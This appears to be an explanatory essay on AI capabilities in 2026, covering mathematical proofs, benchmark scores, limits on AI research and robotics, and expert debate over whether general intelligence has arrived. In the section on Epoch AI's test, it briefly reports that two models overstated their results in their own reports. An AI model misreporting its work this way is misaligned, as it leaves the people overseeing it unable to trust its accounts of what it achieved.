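The most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog that month. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two sums over a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent. Both proofs come with versions a computer can check. In the same month AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out.

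The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

A model cannot copy the proof of an open problem from its training text, so these results rule out the view that language models only retrieve what people have written. They also weaken an argument by Krakauer and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that a gifted mathematician is much closer to a system for making analogies than to a vast assembly of calculators. If an assembly of calculators can settle VP ≠ VNP, that difference matters less than it seemed to. But the results show high ability in one field, where answers are easy to check, more than they show broad ability.

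METR's measurements cover longer and more practical work, though mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence that progress is not confined to fields where answers are easy to check.

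### Where the systems fall short

Research requires deciding what to try as well as carrying out the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

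In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These tests cover one method and two questions, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The 15 per cent figure may not be a lasting limit, given that ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 in about six months. The contrast with mathematics is still interesting, because machine-learning experiments give slow, noisy and expensive feedback, while a mistake in a proof can be found at once.

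Models are also limited in what they can learn during use. They can learn from a few examples within a conversation, and files like those in Frieder's system let them keep what they learned. This works for facts and rules that fit into notes, but less well for skills that people acquire by practice and cannot put into words, such as recognising from a zebra's gait that it is unwell.

Systems are furthest behind on physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these tasks out of their definition because it is meant to measure cognitive ability. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household tasks in a simulated home, the winning system earned 26 per cent of the available credit, including credit for partly finished tasks. It had thousands of human demonstrations to learn from. Robots may well have improved in the year since.

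### Has general intelligence arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning and cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that machines already have general intelligence. By this they mean enough breadth and depth across many fields. They think a machine need not be expert in everything, since no person is, and need not think as people do. They also argue that a model can have an ability even if it learned it inefficiently, and that intelligence does not need a body. The ARC-AGI-3 scores and the proofs came later and have strengthened their case. Its weak point is memory, because a colleague who could never learn the job would seem to lack something more basic than expertise.

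Other researchers expect general intelligence soon but do not say it is here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February interview with Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning on more kinds of tasks will lead to general skills, just as training on more varied text did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. The studies of transfer partly support this.

According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal interview, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used to expect general intelligence in five to ten years, shortened this to three to five early in 2026, and by October expected it in two to three. He still regards high scores on fixed sets of questions as narrow optimisation. He would instead give an AI only the science known before 1901 and test whether it could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. The proof of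 VP ≠ VNP would not be enough, because people had already stated the problem, whereas Einstein had to find the right question.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun called general intelligence a mistaken idea, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun also thinks that language models are the wrong approach because they learn from descriptions of the world rather than from the world itself. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to try a different approach, building systems that predict the consequences of actions.

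Ilya Sutskever doubts how well models generalise. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared them to a student who had practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well would, he said, probably have the better career. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform how models generalise, and expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which put GPT-5 little more than halfway to AGI. Models that write and run programs, as the leading contest entries do, already combine networks with symbols to some extent, though the networks learned to do so themselves.

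ARC Prize, Chollet's organisation, has changed its view more than the other sceptics. After its 2025 contest it wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI" (ARC Prize, 2025). In September 2026 it called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, and it is now looking for tests of open-ended invention and of self-improving systems.
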